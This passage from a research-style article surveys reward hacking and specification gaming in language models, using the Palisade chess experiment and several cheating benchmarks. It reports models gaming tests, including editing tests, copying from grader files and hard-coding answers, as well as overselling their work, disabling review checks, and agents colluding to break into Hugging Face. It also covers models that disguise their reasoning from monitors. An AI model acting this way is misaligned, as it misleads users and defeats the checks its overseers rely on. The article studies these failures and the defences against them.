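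Defenders of the experiment replied that unclear tasks are central to specification gaming. OpenAI's boat also did what its score rewarded, and nobody defended it by saying the score was ambiguous. The defenders added that people give agents similar instructions in practice. A programmer may tell an agent to keep working until a set of failing tests passes, without telling it not to delete the tests.

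They also argued that the models knew what a game of chess is. Nearly every chess game follows the same rules, and most of the models kept to them when given the same instructions. The critics answered that a model can know the rules without knowing whether it faces a chess game or a puzzle that happens to involve one. If the critics are right, all the models that played honestly misread the situation, and o1-preview and o3 understood it better. The weaker models may have misread it, but this explanation is less convincing for o1, which was more capable than o1-preview.

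In a losing position, o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Both critics and defenders have used this sentence. Critics can argue that it is an accurate reading of the instructions, while defenders can reply that o1-preview had considered the other reading, in which fairness mattered, and set it aside without asking which one the user meant.

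The two sides are partly answering different questions. The behaviour can be specification gaming even if the instruction was ambiguous, because specification gaming requires only a gap between the instruction and the intended goal. The boat-racing agent had no information that it was supposed to race, and its behaviour still counts as specification gaming. The intended goal is more complicated in the chess case, because Palisade wanted to see what a model would do when it could not win. The goal is therefore that of an imagined user who wants a real game.

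Ambiguity matters much more to a claim about character, such as the claim that a model can't be trusted. The researchers drew a conclusion of this kind. They ask why it matters if AI cheats, given that most people would, and answer that AIs should be trustworthy and should "help humans, and not cheat them". A model that took one of two reasonable readings doesn't support that conclusion unless it would act the same way when it had good reason to think the user would object.

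### Changing the wording

Palisade tried some variations of the instructions, and models cheated more when the engine was called "powerful". According to Klein, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating in more than two-thirds of games when told that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". These additions make honest play look hopeless and arguably suggest that the user expects something else. However, o3 still cheated when the researchers left out the invitation to look around or the word "powerful". The invitation therefore cannot explain all of o3's behaviour, although it may have mattered more for o1-preview.

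A later experiment shows how much one sentence in a prompt can affect a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs published a similar test, in which the model plays an unnamed opponent, actually Stockfish, on a computer where it can also reach a chess engine. Asking that engine for a move during the game counts as cheating. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *CheatBench*, first with Valentine's wording and then with one sentence changed. Both times, they told the model that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. In Valentine's wording, the stated aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms, and in the new wording it was to measure its "chess ability with other players".

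| Model | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 18 of 20 games | 3 of 20 games |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 6 of 20 games | 0 of 20 games |

Phan and colleagues blame the original sentence for setting an obviously impossible task, which leaves a model unsure what the user expects. Their result supports the critics of Palisade's design, since Palisade's task was impossible in the same way. Only the description changed between the two versions, and the opponent was equally strong in both. However, the new sentence also mentions other players, which suggests an ordinary contest with ordinary rules. The test can't show which of these differences mattered more.

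Phan and colleagues also built their own board-game tests. The model starts from a favourable position in chess or Go and plays another language model, so it has a realistic chance of winning honestly. A configuration file reveals the address of a game engine, and calling the engine counts as cheating. Some models cheated even though the task was not impossible, with rates across both games ranging from zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7.

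The researchers then repeated the chess games with four models, adding one of two reminders to the instructions. One reminder told the model to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. The other was "Don't cheat!"

| Model | No reminder (chess and Go) | Own work (chess) | "Don't cheat!" (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
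| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 73% | 87% |

The first column includes Go and the others do not, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. The last column is still informative, because getting moves from an engine is the best-known way to cheat at chess, and a model that does it after reading "Don't cheat!" cannot plausibly have thought it was allowed. Ambiguity may explain what Astra did without a reminder, but it does not explain what Gemini did after being told not to cheat.

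Phan and colleagues argue that a ban also has a drawback as a test, because it turns the task into one of following instructions and signals that somebody may be checking. Many everyday duties are unwritten. An interviewer doesn't list every forbidden form of help but still expects candidates to do their own work, and people judge plagiarism by similar unwritten expectations. By this standard, Astra's 25% without a reminder still counts against it, because honest play was the natural expectation in that setting.

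The program that connects a model to the computer also affects the results. Most of the figures above come from running each model in its own developer's software. When Phan and colleagues instead used a general-purpose program for the board games, Astra's rate rose from 25% to 57.5%, while the rate for another model, Kimi K3, fell from 31% to 14%. Palisade's four-step cycle could have had an effect of similar size in either direction, so Palisade's percentages describe models run in that particular setting.

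### Giving the model an honest way to win

A model in Palisade's experiment could only lose or hack. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the result as showing what a model does "when honesty and goal achievement come apart", and contrasts it with an experiment in which the model gains nothing by hiding a fault. The researchers Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's environment to remove the forced choice. They dropped the four-step cycle, concealed the code that identified the opponent as Stockfish, and added a legitimate way to get help.

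Their main test used a form of tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, in which four in a row wins. A model earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. At any time, it could request a hint giving the best move, for a fixed deduction of points. If the deduction was 7 points, a model that won with one hint finished with 3 points, while a model that cheated successfully finished with 10. Each model first lost a practice game, which gave it evidence that the opponent was strong.

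In tic-tac-toe, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly used hints when the point penalty for a hint was small, and cheated more as it rose. With a penalty of 11, winning with a hint leaves the model with −1 point, the same as losing, and all three almost never used one. The pattern was similar in chess, and in both games Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. When hints weren't available in tic-tac-toe, each model cheated either almost always or almost never, which revealed much less about how it chose.

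These results bear on whether the models thought cheating was allowed. A model that cared only about points and saw nothing wrong with the exploit should never give up even a few points for a hint, since the exploit takes none away. Gerson and Aditya suggest that the models may be weighing points against a bias towards playing fairly. Other explanations are possible. For example, a model might doubt that the exploit will work or suspect that the scoring will detect it.

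GPT-5's reasoning gives more direct evidence. Gerson and Aditya restarted the model 200 times from just after it lost the practice game, and it cheated 43 times. They list ten of those 43 runs in which it had expressed ethical concerns beforehand. In one, it considered altering the board and wrote, "It feels like cheating, even though the instructions don't directly forbid it", and then cheated. The dispute over Palisade's experiment is about nearly the same point. But OpenAI publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may omit or distort parts of it.

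Two smaller findings help to interpret Palisade's design. Losing the practice game made o3 and GPT-5 more likely to cheat than winning it did, but merely telling o3 that it had lost made little difference. o3 also cheated more often after trying to read the opponent's code, even though the attempt failed and it learned nothing. An instruction to look around might therefore encourage cheating even if the model finds no weakness. The researchers traced this effect in only four of o3's games and did not find it in GPT-5.

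### Learning to game from harmless examples

When models behave differently under identical instructions, the difference must come from the models, but it could have many causes. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) deliberately varied one possible cause by fine-tuning language models (training finished models a little further) on 1,073 examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded. The examples were harmless in themselves and did not involve chess, but the fine-tuned models then tampered with a chess task modelled on Palisade's.

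This matters to the dispute because the chess instructions were just as ambiguous after the training as before. The ambiguity allowed the behaviour, and what the models had learned elsewhere made it more likely. The models learned by imitating written examples, without being rewarded for trying things out, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that can lead to this behaviour.

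The training also made some models misbehave in ways unrelated to any score. Training only on examples of cheating on coding tests increased gaming but did not cause this wider misbehaviour. Mixing in a large amount of ordinary training data reduced the wider misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that gaming can spread from one task to another, but not that o1-preview or o3 learned it this way, since developers do not normally train models on a collection of deliberate cheats.

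### A rule the model could state

In the story of the pawn and the king, the move generator lists promotion to a king as a legal move, so the program has no way to know that it is illegal. The language models could correctly explain the rules of chess if asked. They changed the record of the game or the opponent, whereas the program only chose a move from the list it was given.

Changing the record is tampering in much the same sense as when Eurisko's heuristic H59 added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Using a second copy of Stockfish is different because every move is legal and the record stays accurate, but it breaks the convention that players choose their own moves, which no move generator encodes.

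The two cases also differ in how a designer could repair them. Adding the missing rule to the pawn program's move generator would end the illegal promotions, because the search can choose only from the moves it receives. Adding a sentence to a language model's instructions can influence what the model chooses, but it doesn't remove any of the options. In the chess games that Phan and colleagues ran, "Don't cheat!" was enough to stop GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash called the engine in 87% of its games with the same instruction.

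## What test suites and records of use show about present-day models

Companies ask language models to write software, answer customers and sort email, and in that work a test result or a customer rating can stand in for the goal, as points do in a game. Researchers can work out how often models exploit such measures if they give several models the same tasks and count every run. They can't get that rate from catalogues of anecdotes.

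### Eight settings with a loophole

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes eight test settings. In each, a model can score well by doing something its user or developer would not want:

- **Customer service.** A chatbot has to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. It can leave out the link when the customer is hostile.
- **Email.** The model tells a user which messages to read. One message recommends replacing the model with a better email assistant.
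- **Data entry.** One of the task files is empty. The model knows that the checking program looks only for an answer in the right format, so it can invent one.
- **Sales.** On the last day of the quarter, the valid sales fall short of the model's quota. It can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount.
- **Coding (easy and hard problems).** One test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program cannot pass them all.
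- **Multiple choice (two settings).** In one, the model learns that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. In the other, it chooses between good behaviour and a harmful action with a high reward.

In the first two settings, the researchers measured gaming by comparing two situations, so they did not have to guess why a model acted as it did. If a chatbot leaves out the link in 30% of hostile conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 20%. A chatbot that left it out only by mistake would do so equally often in both. For the email assistant, the comparison was a message that recommended replacing a different assistant.

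Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Palisade's chess experiment suggested that reasoning models game more often, but it compared models that differed in many ways. The new study used four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developer had made one model by giving the other reasoning training. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 54%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning, and the next smallest was 56%.

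The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the models' reasoning training consisted of maths and coding problems, so they may have learned to exploit tests during that training. The researchers could not check this, and some of the increase may reflect greater ability. Before reasoning training, some models had trouble getting far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

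Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning off as with it on.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more direct test of what training does. OpenAI and Apollo Research told o3 what people wanted and what a grading program would reward, then examined which it followed when the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

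### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and forbade changes to the tests, so any model that passed must have broken the instructions. With one expected value altered, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks built from short programming problems and 76% of those built from bugs in large software projects.

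Some models edited the tests. Others returned an object that evaluated as equal to anything a test compared it with, or counted how often a test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly. These tricks take skill, and Zhong and colleagues counted only passes, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would not have been counted as cheating. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher cheating rates. Newer Claude models were an exception, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

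Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that had honest solutions, such as searching log files. Fixed rules, applied to a full record of each model's actions, flagged six kinds of exploit. In one run, o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log. It found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the checking program, inferred that the program would never open the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty file.

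Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
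| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions the rules flagged o3 in 11.8% of runs and never flagged Opus, so ability alone cannot explain the differences. All 13 models exploited more on the harder versions, where an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Chance could explain the small increases for the two Claude models, but not the pattern across all 13.

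DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same underlying network, but DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was about 23 times V3's. In the eight-setting study, the rate for the finished reasoning model, R1, was 56% higher than V3's. Both studies found an increase, but its size differed, as did the tasks and the models compared with V3. Thaman also points out that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning.

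The rules record what a model did but not whether it thought this was allowed. Thaman did not instruct o3 to stay away from the grader's file, and a person might open it out of curiosity. The invented results are harder to explain innocently.

### Why the suites disagree about ability

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues found, with weaker models gaming more. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in the way a real user would, and the written description required the combinations to work. The measure of reward hacking is

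Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Almost every agent did well on the visible tests, but weaker models passed fewer of the hidden ones. Large gaps between visible and hidden test scores were also more common on larger tasks. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points.

One agent, asked to write a compiler, worked out the correct output for every visible test in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the surrounding search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

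In the other case, an agent wrote a database that handled each type of query separately and failed when a query combined several types. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this failure as deliberate, and they found such failures far more common than deliberate exploits. An unskilled programmer trying to build the whole database could produce the same gap. The measure therefore counts a good deal of poor work as gaming, which helps explain why weaker models look worse.

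*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. A language model that judged the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases, and detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did.

| Suite | What counts as gaming | Relation to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the description | More capable models generally game more, but newer Claude models less than an older one |
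| Thaman | An action that the rules flag as an exploit | No simple relation; training and task difficulty matter |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Weaker models game more |

A more capable model can carry out more exploits, but it can also finish more tasks honestly. Zhong and colleagues removed the honest solution, so their tests could show only the first effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a stronger model could close the gap by writing a better program. Developers also differ in how hard they train their models not to cheat, which may be why Claude models break the pattern in one suite and have the lowest rates in another. Pan and colleagues' earlier experiments with simulated tasks also gave mixed results.

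In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

### Asking a model not to cheat

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to play fair. METR tried this in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results:

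| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with METR having run each version 20 times. If so, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs and could easily be chance, as could the rise to 95%. The table is still good evidence that none of these sentences came close to stopping the behaviour. Rogero does not give METR's criteria for classifying a run as reward hacking. The wording of the instructions partly makes up for this, because when a prompt asks for only intended methods, using one the model recognises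 as unintended is hard to justify.

Zhong and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions, at least on small tasks. With loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of their short problems when the tests contradicted one another. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. Similar changes reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

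*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports an effect closer to METR's. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so a misunderstanding of the rules cannot explain those submissions.

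In the eight-setting study, banning the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task but reduced it much less in the coding tasks. The researchers add that a real user would rarely know which exploit to ban.

Giving a model an honest way to stop can work better, as Gerson and Aditya's hints did in their board games. When Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task and end the run, GPT-5's cheating on the large tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the data-entry setting, when the instructions said to skip any unsolvable task, every model's rate dropped below 3% except Grok 4's, which was 7%. The same option helped less in the coding settings. Some gaming thus seems to come from tasks that leave a model no acceptable way to finish, but this doesn't explain all of it, because models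 also cheated on Thaman's solvable tasks.

Thaman reduced exploits most overall by changing the environment instead of the instructions. Protecting the grader's files, checking each step and enforcing strict formats cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and models completed almost as many tasks as before. These changes, like restoring the chess program's missing promotion rule, stop only exploits that someone has anticipated, and Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler ones.

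### Looking up the answer

An agent can also cheat on a test by doing ordinary research. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test in which agents repair faults in public software. Programmers have already fixed these faults, and their repairs are often online. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had another model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Cursor showed the auditing model the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed.

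The auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding the known answer. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the published repair on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the fault.

Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The audit is stronger evidence that the original score was misleading than that the model could not program. Retrieved answers had accounted for about 55 points of that score (63% of 87.1), but it fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up.

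The auditor judged where an answer came from, not whether the agent believed it was breaking a rule. A programmer who finds an existing fix has usually done a good job, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. Looking up the fix counts as gaming on SWE-bench Pro because the people running it want to know whether the agent can work one out itself. In one less innocent case, an agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote in the exact error message needed to pass them.

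On a related test, the difference in scores between the open and restricted versions grew with each new Claude model at its highest setting, from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The GPT models showed no such increase. Cursor, which sells a competing model called Composer, has a reason to cast doubt on other companies' scores, but Jain also reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points.

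### Skipped checks in everyday work

Everyday work usually has no benchmark score, but agents can still mislead the person who judges the result. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a study of 8,600 coding sessions from its own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Transluce looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

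A language model judged every session against written criteria, and a second model argued the agent's side in each severe case before deciding whether to uphold the verdict. Overselling was judged mainly by whether a reasonable user would be misled, so the judge did not have to prove that the agent meant to lie. A severe case needed either serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or flagrant conduct, such as reasoning that showed the agent knew its claim was false. An honest mistake did not count as flagrant, and skipping a check did not count at all if the user had knowingly agreed to it. In one severe case, an agent switched off a project's requirement for an independent review, added its own changes and switched the requirement back on.

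These rates are far below BAITBENCH's 57.1%, but the two are not comparable because the test suite put a shortcut in every task, whereas many real sessions had no check to evade. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, whose sessions may have stood out because they contained explicit review rules. Transluce also warns against ranking models by its results, since different models worked on different tasks.

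Overselling resembles the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, because both exploit the limits of what the judge can see. Monitor evasion often fits the definition of specification gaming less well. The boat that circled for points followed its score exactly, but an agent that skips a review its user explicitly required has broken the written specification.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

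In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number on the board in the thousands. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

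Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had not built it to do. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task, so unclear instructions do not explain it well.

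### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

Training that rewards gaming may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* had shown this for models that imitated written examples of gaming. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model earned reward for its own exploits. According to Rogero, a model that learned to reward hack was much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Thaman says more cautiously that the effect can happen and that it appeared in some evaluations.

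Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, a standard way to make models better behaved. The misconduct disappeared from casual conversations but persisted in more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A method called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. When a model told to write a proper solution earns reward for tricking a test, the reward also strengthens the habit of ignoring what people ask for. If the instructions instead let the model pass the test by any means, the same reward strengthens a habit of doing what the instructions allow. Developers can still learn from the model's exploits where their scoring is weak.

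This explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers do not yet fully understand why the method works. The method also leaves the faulty score in place. Rogero cites a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues on gaps in such remedies, which found that common interventions can hide misconduct behind triggers in the context, so that a model may behave well in an ordinary test but misbehave when a prompt contains the trigger. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation prompting as one defence among several.

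Another defence is to monitor the reasoning that models write down before they act. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that read only the reasoning could miss the other 28%. Using such a monitor to penalise models during training is also risky. Rogero cites work by Baker and other OpenAI researchers in which models learned to disguise their reasoning while they continued to hack.

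Developers may also fail to notice gaming while training rewards it. Rogero, drawing on a talk about the Hugging Face attack, says that OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July 2026 revealed what they were doing. OpenAI withdrew the access the models had gained, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that the training had reinforced this behaviour. That fits Anthropic's result, but nobody has reported a comparison with the same models trained without the exploits.
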